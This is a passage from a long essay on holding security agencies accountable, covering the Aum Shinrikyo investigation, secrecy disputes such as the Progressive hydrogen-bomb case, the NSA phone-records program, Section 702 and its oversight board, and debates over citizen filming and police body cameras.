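The change most likely to have brought the raid forward was a rule letting the national agency send Tokyo detectives to other prefectures. The raid took place 22 days after the kidnapping brought in the Tokyo force. A force that joined on 25 November would have needed longer, because by March the police had already spent three months preparing. Even if it had needed three times as long, the raid would have come on 30 January, seven weeks before the attack.

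Checks on the police may still make attacks harder to prevent. Dividing the police among prefectures makes it harder for a national government to turn all of them against its opponents, so a central force would have weakened that protection. A narrower rule would have been enough, such as one letting forces work together on mass killings while still requiring a warrant for each search. But police leaders would also have had to use the new power, and the rule could not have made them less cautious about religion.

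An earlier raid might not have prevented every attack. Aum still had a stock of sarin in December, so rumors of a raid then might have provoked an attack with more gas. The raids of 22 March did not stop the group at once. On 5 May someone found another poison gas device at Shinjuku, one of Tokyo's busiest stations, before it could work. On 16 May, the day police arrested Asahara, a letter bomb blew the fingers off a secretary's hand at the Tokyo governor's office.

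### How lax policing still disrupted the program

Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig led a study of Aum's weapons program, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), based on interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders. The study called Japanese policing "remarkably lax" but found that occasional police action was highly disruptive and led the group to shelve its weapons work several times, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

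The clearest example is the land-fraud case of 1990. Police arrested three leaders without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. A key member told Danzig's team that the group expected a raid after the arrests and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological program until 1992. In July 1994, the smell at Kamikuishiki brought police to the gate. Members then apparently destroyed the truck they had used in Matsumoto, and the Senate staff thought this may have limited what the group could do in Tokyo.

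A newspaper report had a similar effect. After the Yomiuri Shimbun reported the residue on New Year's Day, Aum stopped work at the plant, disguised it as a place of worship and spent until the end of February destroying illegal chemicals. A free press had done more to reduce the stock than the police had, although members kept some material and used it for the subway attack.

These episodes are good evidence for enforcing ordinary laws early. The officers did not have to understand the plot, because the plotters did not know how much the police knew. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, suggested that responding firmly to small crimes might make later, larger ones less likely. The group's violence had escalated from secretly disposing of a body to killing individuals, then to attacking crowds.

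But pressuring a group without arresting its leaders can also make it more dangerous. According to an official history on the Ministry of Justice's website, Aum saw its defeat in the 1990 election and the searches that autumn as persecution by the state. It attacked the subway because it expected a raid. Disrupting such a group gives police time, which they have to use to find out who is in charge and what the group is hiding.

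### From restraint to crackdown

After the subway attack, the police gave up their earlier restraint. Between 23 March and 4 September 1995 they carried out more than 500 raids on about 300 places and arrested 398 followers, some for minor traffic and licensing offences. The country's chief prosecutor had told his staff to apply every law they could. Seisui Kamigaki, who led the investigation for Tokyo prosecutors, later described the work as a series of acts close to illegal and compared it to wartime. He was convinced the public would approve. One of Asahara's lawyers maintained that more than 90 per cent of followers had nothing to do with the crimes.

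The courts moved more slowly but still took only seven months. In June 1995 the governor of Tokyo and prosecutors asked the Tokyo District Court to dissolve Aum's religious corporation. The court agreed in October, and the Supreme Court rejected Aum's last appeal in January 1996. Aum lost its legal status and its property, but its followers could still meet and worship.

The government then tried to ban the group itself under a 1952 law against subversive activities. In 1997 an independent commission refused, because it saw no clear and present danger that Aum would kill again. Of the checks in the Aum case, this one most clearly overruled the guardian.

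Conflict over Aum continued after the refusal. Residents built watchtowers outside its communes, and some towns illegally refused to register followers as residents. In December 1999, parliament passed a law on groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder in only about 20 days. Critics said the law violated religious freedom, according to *The Application of the Subversive Activities Prevention Law and Aum Shinrikyo* (2001). The government applied for an order against Aum on the day the law took effect, and a court later dismissed a claim that the law and the order were unconstitutional.

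Under the law, the group must report its members' names and addresses, its property and its activities every three months, and officials may inspect its buildings. The Public Security Intelligence Agency must ask the independent commission for each order, which can last at most three years. The commission must let the group respond. The government must report to parliament every year and consider every five years whether to repeal the law.

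These checks have not ended the surveillance. The commission renewed it eight times between 2003 and 2024, and in November 2026 the agency asked for a ninth renewal, as the Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported. One ground for an order is that the person behind the murders still influences the group. The government executed Asahara in 2018, but the Ministry of Justice maintains that his influence remains almost absolute, citing the photographs, videos and chants that followers use in worship. This may well be true, but because he is dead, the group will find it hard to prove that his influence has ended.

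The restrictions have tightened. Aleph, the main successor group, and two smaller ones had about 1,650 members in Japan, according to the Ministry of Justice's report to parliament for 2024. Officials carried out 37 inspections that year. Because Aleph kept leaving things out of its reports, the commission had imposed four six-month orders on it since March 2023, barring it from accepting donations and from using certain buildings. The ministry reported that Aleph's fundraising stalled and its recruitment slowed. All three groups sued over the renewals of 2021 and 2024, but every court that had ruled by the end of 2024 sided with the government.

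According to the Saitama police, the commission found in September 2025 that Asahara's widow and second son belonged to Aleph. Adnkronos reported in *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* that the son is seeking damages from the government over events around an attempted inspection and a police search of their home earlier that year.

The 1999 law would not have solved the problem the police faced in 1994. It applies only to a group whose members have already committed mass murder, so officials could not have used it before Matsumoto. To use it afterwards, they would have had to establish that Aum was responsible, which would already have given them grounds for an ordinary warrant.

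## How much secrecy enforcement needs

In the Aum case, one press report helped the police by leading the group to destroy chemicals, but another may have hurt them by warning the group of the raid. Whether a guardian needs secrecy depends on what it would hide: the people it is watching, its methods, knowledge that would help an attacker, or the rules it follows.

### What a guardian may want to hide

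Keeping an investigation secret from its targets is the easiest kind of secrecy to defend, at least for a while, since suspects who find out may flee or attack early. But the need for secrecy usually ends with the investigation, and innocent targets can't contest a mistake until they learn of it. American law on criminal wiretaps accounts for this by normally requiring the judge to have the target notified within 90 days of the end of the tap. Targets of intelligence wiretaps usually find out only if the government wants to use the results against them in court.

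Hiding a surveillance method makes sense if people who knew about it could easily avoid it. A smuggler who knows which roads have cameras will take another road. But criminals have known for generations that police tap phones, and police still catch them that way. Bostrom's freedom tags would work even if everyone understood them. Secrecy about methods can also weaken prosecutions. The FBI made local police sign agreements not to reveal how they used devices that imitate phone towers, and some prosecutors dropped evidence or charges to avoid explaining the devices in court.

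Dangerous knowledge may have to stay secret for much longer, because an attacker can use a recipe decades after somebody publishes it. The government then has to enforce restrictions it cannot fully explain, like the ban on physics in the easy nukes story. Bostrom added that an opponent of such a ban might publish the secret on his own, perhaps to support his view that the ban did not work.

Hiding the rules is the hardest kind of secrecy to justify. Voters and legislators are supposed to have agreed to the rules about what the guardian may do, and to whom. In Weingast's game, citizens can restrain a ruler only if they agree on what counts as abuse, and they cannot do that if they have never seen the limits. The guardian can usually publish such rules without naming a target, although a very specific rule may give away a method. Some thresholds are also worth concealing, since money launderers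 who know that American banks report cash deposits above $10,000 will deposit slightly less.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 The Progressive, a political monthly in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He and his editors believed that officials used secrecy to keep citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and they wanted to show that an outsider could work out even this secret.

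The government sued to stop them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he still blocked it in March because a mistaken ruling for the magazine could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

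The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, other people went looking for the secret, and one found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because officials had declassified them by mistake. In September, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, gave much of the same information in a letter printed by a Madison newspaper. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article in November. No higher court decided whether the ban was lawful.

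Warren's reasoning could justify suppressing almost anything that officials linked to nuclear war. It also relied heavily on those officials' account of the danger, and the editors could not see some of the evidence against them because it was secret. Morland's complaint was fair in this respect.

The case is much weaker evidence that publishing dangerous knowledge is safe. Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article, but lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and only a few governments have the materials and factories. But if a trained biologist could make a deadly germ from written instructions, printing them as a protest could lead to millions of deaths. Morland could have criticized the secrecy rules without printing the design, though the design was his proof that an outsider could work it out.

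### Oversight by people let into the secret

Governments usually deal with this problem by letting a few outsiders see what the public cannot. The United States uses closed courts, legislative committees, inspectors general and an independent board. Each can check a guardian without warning its targets but depends on the guardian in some way.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it received about 34,000 applications and refused 11. The refusal count understates the court's scrutiny, because government lawyers hold back or rewrite weak applications. In one three-month period in 2013, about a quarter of the applications changed substantially after the judges asked questions. But the judges still missed omissions in the Carter Page applications. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other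 side in cases that raise new legal issues.

Members of the intelligence committees can question officials and cut budgets, but they may not tell voters what they have learned. Inspectors general can open files and interview agents, but presidents can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

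Overseers can also become too sympathetic to the agency they oversee. They depend on its officials for explanations, hear little from its critics in classified meetings, and may need its goodwill to get documents. This bias is hard to prove, because an overseer who agrees with the agency may be right.

Adding overseers helps less when they all rely on the same report from the agency. If three bodies each had an independent 80 per cent chance of noticing an abuse, all three would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if their shared report leaves out one abuse in five, they will all miss the same 20 per cent. An overseer therefore needs its own access to the agency's records. Some researchers hope that cryptographic proofs could show that an agency has followed a rule without revealing its targets.

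### The telephone records program

The clearest test of these bodies is a program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the 11 September attacks. Section 215 let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. The law was public, but the government and the court kept their interpretation of it secret. From May 2006 the court accepted that the phone records of nearly everyone in the country were relevant, on the grounds that the National Security Agency (NSA) needed the whole collection to find the few calls that mattered.

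The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Analysts were supposed to start from a number they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts' contacts, and one step further. If each number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would cover more than 65,000 numbers.

The court knew about the program but did not know how the NSA ran it. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that for more than two years the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of nearly 18,000 numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of them met the required standard. Judge Reggie Walton tightened the court's control, and the program continued. No judge on the court wrote a full opinion explaining why the program was lawful until August 2013, more than seven years after the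 first order.

Congress did no better. Before it renewed Section 215 in 2011, the administration prepared a description of the program for legislators, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the program, could say only that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government interpreted the law. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong, but Senate rules kept him from saying so.

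In June 2013 The Guardian published a court order, leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The order mainly revealed a rule, but Snowden also leaked a great deal about methods the NSA used against foreign targets, where the argument for secrecy was stronger.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then reviewed the program. Congress had set up the board on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission, and its members can read classified files but cannot stop a program. In January 2014 three of its five members concluded that the program was illegal, as PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* also records. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.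 In seven years the program had helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to militants in Somalia, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

A supporter of a strong guardian can reply that the program was meant to stop another 11 September, and that seven years is a short trial. If such a plot had a 5 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance of seeing none in seven years would be about 70 per cent (0.95⁷). The finding is therefore better evidence about everyday counterterrorism than about the rarest attacks. But the board pointed out that agents could usually get the records they needed by asking phone companies about particular numbers. The same would be true in a rare plot, though getting the records might take longer.

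In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The next month Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection in November and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA stopped using the replacement system in 2019, after it had repeatedly received records it had no right to, and Section 215 expired in March 2020. A court and two committees had known about the original program for seven years without ending it, and it ended about two and a half years after the public learned of it.

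### The board loses its members

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democrats on the oversight board, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, and their *Complaint* (LeBlanc and Felten, 2025) gives 27 January as the date of their removal. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) explained that the board had four members and needed three to conduct business. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. The article also reported that Kash Patel, the FBI's director, had closed an FBI office set up in 2020 to uncover misuse of surveillance.

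LeBlanc and Felten argued that the removals were meant solely to leave the board without a quorum, so that Congress and the public would learn less. Their case came before Reggie Walton, the judge who had dealt with the NSA's violations in 2009. In May 2025 he ruled that Congress had created an independent body whose members the president could not dismiss at will, and ordered the board to take LeBlanc and Felten back. In July an appeals court put his order on hold because the law did not clearly limit the president's power to remove them.

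The case then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the court ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. The board's former members may still have an argument, because Judge Gregory Katsas suggested in an earlier case that protection from removal might survive for bodies with "purely advisory functions", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* reported. The same lack of power that makes the board a weak check might therefore protect its members. But Katsas was one of the three judges who put Walton's order on hold.

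The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the former members. Four days later, an appeals panel considered removals at two small government boards, according to Birle (2026) in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. This board was presumably one of the two.

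LeBlanc told Hendrix, in *Watching the Watchers*, that a single member cannot issue board reports. Williams responded that a policy the full board adopted in October 2024 lets the staff continue and publish their work while one member remains. The policy preserves some oversight, but it also lets one person speak for a board that Congress designed for debate among its members.

### Section 702 in 2026

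The board's next major report covered Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect what Americans write to those targets, and the FBI can search those messages for a particular American without a warrant.

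In 2023 the board's three Democrats recommended that a court approve such searches before agents read the results. The Democratic administration opposed the requirement, warning that it could slow urgent investigations, as Tucker reported for the Associated Press. Trump later dismissed all three members. Williams had opposed their recommendation. In April 2026, less than three weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, the board released a staff report that largely praised the law. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that civil liberties groups doubted the report's validity.

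The report may still be right about the program's value. It found that 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025 contained information from Section 702, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026). This shows that officials use the information a great deal, but frequent use is a less demanding test than the one the board applied in 2014, when it asked whether a program had changed the outcome of any investigation. The figure also gives no information about the searches for Americans, which are the subject of the dispute over warrants.

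Congress could not settle that dispute. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how it gave itself ten more days in April, while lawmakers from both parties held out for a warrant requirement. Attempts at another temporary extension failed "in bipartisan fashion", according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and the law lapsed on 12 June.

Collection under Section 702 continued after Congress let the law expire, because the surveillance court approves it for a year at a time and the law allows it to continue until that approval runs out. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explained that companies still had to comply, though some lawmakers feared that they would challenge the law in court and stop handing over data in the meantime. The court last approved the collection in March 2026, in an order that nobody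 outside the government has been able to read. The Brennan Center calculates that the approval lasts until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired. In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore Section 702, warning that delay would put lives at risk. By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill.

How much of judges' time a warrant rule would take depends on the number of searches. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, after Congress had written the FBI's internal approval rules into law in 2024. If a judge spent an hour on each search, the rule would have required about 60 full-time judges in 2022 and about four in 2025. An emergency procedure like the one for wiretaps could cover searches that cannot wait. The harder objection is that agents often search at the start of an inquiry, before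 they have the evidence a judge would want, as in the Moussaoui case.

These figures come from the agencies themselves. The intelligence director's office wrote that searches had "slightly increased" from 2024 to 2025, although they rose 34 per cent, from 5,518 to 7,413. Outsiders can see the discrepancy because the office published both numbers, but they cannot check in the same way whether the FBI counted every search. The FBI has also closed the office that looked for misuse.

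## Whether citizens can watch the watchers

If official overseers can lose their jobs or see only what an agency shows them, citizens may want to watch the agency themselves. Almost everyone now carries a camera, so citizens can do some of this without a security clearance or a seat in Congress.

### Brin's two cities

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the physicist and science fiction writer David Brin imagined two cities with a camera on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one city, the cameras report only to the police. In the other, anyone can view any camera's feed on a wristwatch. Citizens of the second city can also look inside police headquarters, where they watch bookings and the camera control room. A police officer in this city takes great care to respect a teenage shoplifter's rights during an arrest,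 because the officer knows that strangers are watching.

Brin thought people would have to choose between these cities because nobody can stop surveillance. Cameras get smaller and cheaper every year, and the rich, the police and the technically skilled would get around any ban. He cited the novelist Robert Heinlein's prediction that privacy laws would mainly "make the bugs smaller". Lawmakers could then decide only whether ordinary people may watch too. Brin wanted them to, because he thought that criticism was the only cure for error and that leaders hate being criticized.

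Brin also argued that openness can protect privacy. People in a restaurant rarely stare at other tables, partly because someone would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a peeper could poke a hole and stare unseen. He did not claim that openness is always better than secrecy, and homes in his open city remain private.

Brin's claim that surveillance is unstoppable is more convincing for hidden cameras than for government programs. A national system needs staff, money and usually the help of companies. Courts and legislatures have shut some down, including the Dutch welfare fraud system and the bulk collection of American phone records. But the phone program ran in secret for years first, which supports his doubts about relying on rules that the public cannot check.

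### Recording from below

In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) named the narrower idea of people using surveillance tools to observe those in authority. They formed the word "sousveillance" from the French for "below" and "to watch". (This is the engineer Steve Mann, not the sociologist Michael Mann.)

In 2001 Mann and his students went into the streets and shops of a large Canadian city wearing cameras and screens that showed people their own images. Passers-by mostly accepted it. Shop staff and guards often objected, most strongly in places with many surveillance cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewelry stores. Staff and guards were more tolerant if the wearer seemed unable to stop recording or said an employer required it. These were street performances without a comparison group, so they suggest how guards react but can't establish how common each reaction is.

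Brin wants general openness, in which citizens, companies and police can all see each other. Sousveillance is meant to correct an imbalance, so it only requires people with less power to record those with more. Mann and colleagues called a world in which everyone could observe everyone a "coveillance society", and warned that universal watching might end up serving whoever already held power. Brin is less worried about this, and calls sousveillance "the wellspring of freedom" on *DAVID BRIN's transparency page*.

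The two ideas also differ in how much they depend on the guardian's cooperation. Brin's city works only if the police open their control room, whereas a bystander can start filming without their help.

### Equal visibility and unequal power

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objected that people can be equally visible to each other and still have unequal power. A police officer who sees someone's identity card can search databases, open a file or put the person on a watch list, but the person gains no comparable power by seeing the officer's card. Schneier suggested that the more power people already have, the more they gain from new information.

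As an invented example, suppose citizens have an exponent of 1 and the police have an exponent of 2. Each side has 3 units of information about the other without surveillance and 10 with it.

| Who watches | Citizens' benefit | Police benefit | Police advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3² = 9 | 3 times |
| Only the police | 3 | 10² = 100 | 33 times |
| Both | 10 | 10² = 100 | 10 times |
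| Only citizens | 10 | 3² = 9 | 0.9 times |

In this example, citizens do much better when they and the police can watch each other than when only the police can watch, as Brin argued. But they are still further behind than if nobody watched, as Schneier argued. Schneier preferred something close to the last row, with cameras on police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, but no mass surveillance of the public.

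Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replied that powerful people gain even more from secrets than from openness. He argued that free societies had dealt with unequal power by setting elites against each other, such as regulators against companies, and by letting citizens pool their influence in campaign groups. In the example, if such groups raised the citizens' exponent to 1.5, citizens would get a benefit of about 32 from two-way visibility, and the police advantage would fall back to about 3 times.

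He also asked who would decide which people were powerful enough to be watched, and whether any elite had ever let itself be blinded. The first question is fairly easy to answer for a guardian, because the law can identify anyone with the power to arrest or search. The second is harder, since a guardian against catastrophe exists partly to watch people. If it must watch everyone, the option in the last row of the table is ruled out, and Brin's two-way arrangement is the best remaining option.

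Schneier's own example is Erik Crespo, whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005, when he was 17. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. A detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. The recording helped Crespo because he had a lawyer and a court that would listen to it.

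### Cameras worn by the police

Brin's example of the careful police officer suggests that people behave better when they know others can see them. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock tested this on a large scale in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, working with the police in Washington, DC, as the force introduced the cameras in 2015 and 2016. They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear a camera and 1,035 to go without, and tracked each group for at least seven months. Most officers complied with their assignment. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

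The cameras made no detectable difference. The main analysis covered 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts. Officers with cameras recorded 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, but the margin of error runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more. They also received 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers, a difference that could also be chance.

One possible explanation is that the cameras affected both groups. On about a third of calls, officers with and without cameras went to the same scene, where those without could expect a colleague's camera to record them. But Yokum and colleagues found no change in either group's behavior after the cameras were introduced. Another possible explanation is that bystanders' phones had already made officers careful. If so, body cameras should matter more at night, when fewer bystanders are filming, but the researchers found no effect then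 either.

Later reviews are somewhat more favorable, especially on complaints.

- Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, combined 30 studies and found 17 per cent fewer complaints. Force fell by 7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They could not tell whether officers had behaved better or people had become less willing to complain.
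- Williams, Weil and colleagues (2021), in *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing*, added two large newer studies. Complaints again fell by 17 per cent, and force by 10 per cent, still not significantly. They estimated that the benefits of cameras were worth almost five times the costs, but this depends heavily on the uncertain reduction in force.
- Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 studies of police reforms, ten of them on body cameras. Force fell by 11 per cent and complaints by 18 per cent, neither significantly.

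These reviews cover many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cameras may well reduce force a little, but nobody has shown that they reliably change how police behave.

A body camera is also a poor test of sousveillance, because the police control it. It points at the citizen, the officer usually decides when to switch it on, and the department keeps the footage. Many officers like the cameras because they protect against false complaints and can counter a bystander's video. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more when officers have little choice about recording. *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* (Cain, 2026) reports that police in New South Wales, Australia, promised in June 2026 to make recording mandatory whenever officers use force or a police power. The police would still hold the recordings.

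### Filming immigration agents

Bystanders' recordings have clearly affected some individual cases. In 1991 George Holliday filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. Four officers stood trial. A state jury did not convict them, but a federal jury convicted two in 1993. In 2020 Minneapolis police first announced that George Floyd had died after a medical incident. A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury convicted the officer of murder.

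Such cases are famous because the video mattered, so they do not show how often a recording changes nothing. No one has tested bystander filming in a trial like the one in Washington.

The surge in American immigration enforcement that began in 2025 has tested what citizens can achieve by filming a force that strongly objects to being filmed. In January 2026 Border Patrol agents in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. Officials said he had approached the agents with a gun. In bystanders' videos he is holding a phone, and an agent appears to take his gun away before the first shot. Within days the administration removed the Border Patrol commander from the city. The videos discredited the official account but did not end the shootings. Immigration agents killed a man in Maine that July, according to Government Executive's *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing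 and protesting immigration agents* (2026).

The ACLU's *Recording and Documenting Police and Federal Agents* (2026) explains that the First Amendment protects people who film officers working in public, though some officers respond with threats, chemical sprays or arrests. Senior officials have treated filming as a threat. MPR News (2026) reported that in July 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem described violence against agents as including videotaping them on operations. Her spokeswoman later called posting such videos "doxing", which usually means publishing someone's private details. In December an attorney general's memo listed doxing law enforcement as domestic terrorism.

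Officials are right to worry that a live video could warn suspects that agents are coming, or that someone who recognizes an agent could threaten his family. These risks are reasons to delay publication or punish threats, but they do not justify a ban on recording an arrest.

Several lawsuits allege that agents have gone further and turned surveillance on the observers:

- In February 2026, observers in Maine accused agents of collecting their personal information and labelling them domestic terrorists, according to Joffe-Block (2026), in *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers*. One of them, Elinor Hilton, had started filming an operation at a Home Depot when agents captured her face and licence plate on their phones.
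- In July, three observers and a privacy group alleged that the department had a secret policy of keeping such data, according to EPIC's *Lawsuit Challenges Secret Government Policy that Collects, Stores, and Uses Personal Information* (2026). The observers also said that the department had revoked their trusted-traveler status, which speeds people through airport checks.
- In September, the campaign group Common Cause asked a judge to bar federal agencies from retaliating against observers anywhere in the country, according to NPR's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026).

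Common Dreams reported that the July complaint quotes a memo telling agents to "capture all images, license plates, identifications" of protesters and others. If the allegations are true, they support Schneier. A masked agent who films an observer can look up her name and address, but she may not be able to identify him from her own video.

Brin claimed in his reply to Schneier that when police arrested people for filming them, judges threw out the case "every time". That was probably too optimistic even then, and it covers only arrests. An official who adds a name to a database or cancels a travel privilege does not have to go before a judge, so the observer has to find out what happened and sue.

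The government can also restrict where cameras may go. The Federal Aviation Administration issued a drone restriction that effectively made it a crime to record immigration agents and their vehicles from the air, according to Cope (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction*. Cope's organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports a legal challenge to the restriction.

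### What a camera would miss

Bystanders can film an arrest in the street, but much of a guardian's work to prevent catastrophe would happen in databases, software and secret orders. Filming would not have revealed COINTELPRO or the phone records program, which came to light through stolen and leaked documents.

Even in the street, a video shows what an agent did but not who told him to do it. ABC7 Chicago's *Chicagoan confronted by agents for filming immigration arrest* (2026) reported on a woman who said an agent had pointed a long gun at her while she was filming. A lawsuit now seeks the directives behind such confrontations. The ACLU has also sued for records of how immigration agents treat photographers, according to PetaPixel's *ACLU Sues ICE for Failing to Turn Over Records* (2026). Mann's performers had a similar problem in the shops, where clerks sent them to managers, managers blamed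 head office, and head offices blamed their insurers.

Brin's cameras in the control room would help only partly. Viewers could see an officer tracking a former girlfriend from camera to camera, but not why software had ranked one person as more dangerous than another. They would need the rules, the error rates and the records of who had searched for whom to understand that.

A live view of the control room would also help plotters, who could see the police coming. Releasing the footage after an investigation would solve this, though viewers could then expose an abuse only after it had happened. Opening every camera to everyone would be worse in Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, because a video of someone building a bomb would show every viewer how to do it.

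Fabricated video is another difficulty. Brin was already worried about photographic fakery in 1998, and AI can now produce convincing footage cheaply. A guardian's enemies could use it to invent an abuse, and a guardian caught in a real one could claim the video was fake. Recordings from several angles are more convincing than one, but only if different people made them, since one forger can produce all the angles. A camera can add a cryptographic signature to show that nobody has altered the file since it was recorded, but if the signature can be traced to the camera's owner, it may also help the guardian find the person who filmed it.

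### Many eyes looking for plots

Citizens with cameras can watch for plotters as well as for abusive police. They are in far more places than any police force, and they may be able to act at once, as the passengers of Flight 93 did. Suppose 200 people live near a hidden laboratory, and each has a 1 per cent chance of noticing and reporting something. The chance that at least one will do so is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). But somebody has to take the report seriously, which did not happen when neighbors complained about Aum's fumes.

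Crowds also accuse the wrong people. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users searched photographs of the spectators for suspects, and some named a missing student who had nothing to do with the attack. In Brin's open city, such amateurs would have access to all the city's cameras.

Bostrom's idea uses the public more carefully. Each anonymized clip would be shown to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would be alerted only if at least ten voted to investigate. Suppose each viewer has a 20 per cent chance of recognizing a real plot and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an innocent clip. If they judge independently, more than 99 per cent of real plots would get at least ten votes, but so would about 3 per cent of innocent clips.

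This could also restrain the guardian, because officials would need the viewers' agreement before they could see the clip or learn who was in it. But someone else would have to choose the clips and viewers. Otherwise the guardian could keep submitting clips of an opponent until one got ten votes. The viewers might also share a prejudice. If many of them distrust people who look foreign, ten votes against an immigrant mixing cleaning products would be much weaker evidence than calculated.

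## Whether checks make enforcement better or worse

A judge who refuses a warrant seems to give up a little safety for someone's privacy. People often describe this as a balance between liberty and security. If they are right, every gain in accountability reduces safety, and a checked guardian is always less effective than an unchecked one.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticized the image in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003). He pointed out that a new threat does not by itself show that reducing liberty will reduce it. Frightened people may want their government to act and feel better once it has, even if the measure would never stop an attack. He also asked who loses liberty and who gains security, since a majority can feel safer when only a small minority loses liberty. Reducing people's liberty also usually gives more power to the state, which may then endanger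 them itself.

Wittes, in *Against A Crude Balance*, preferred to call the relationship a "hostile symbiosis", and noticed that people who reject the image of a balance often keep using it. The image is hard to avoid because it is sometimes accurate. Airport searches take up passengers' time and reduce their privacy, and they make it harder to carry a bomb onto a plane. Waldron's criticism means that someone who proposes such an exchange has to show that it will actually improve security.

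### Rules under pressure

*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) describes a night when Holmes's daughter lay in a coma after a fall and two nurses hurried in to give her blood. One read the blood type aloud from the bag, and the other read it from her chart. Then they swapped and read both again. They took the time to do this, although the transfusion was urgent, because people in a hurry make mistakes and giving the wrong blood could be fatal.

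Holmes argued that urgency is a reason to have rules, whereas defenders of executive discretion usually argue that an emergency leaves no time for them. People under stress freeze, panic, or fix on one danger and miss another, and they are slow to admit mistakes. A rule that a team has practised makes up for some of these failings. He cited a surgeon's report that bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units fell by two-thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist.

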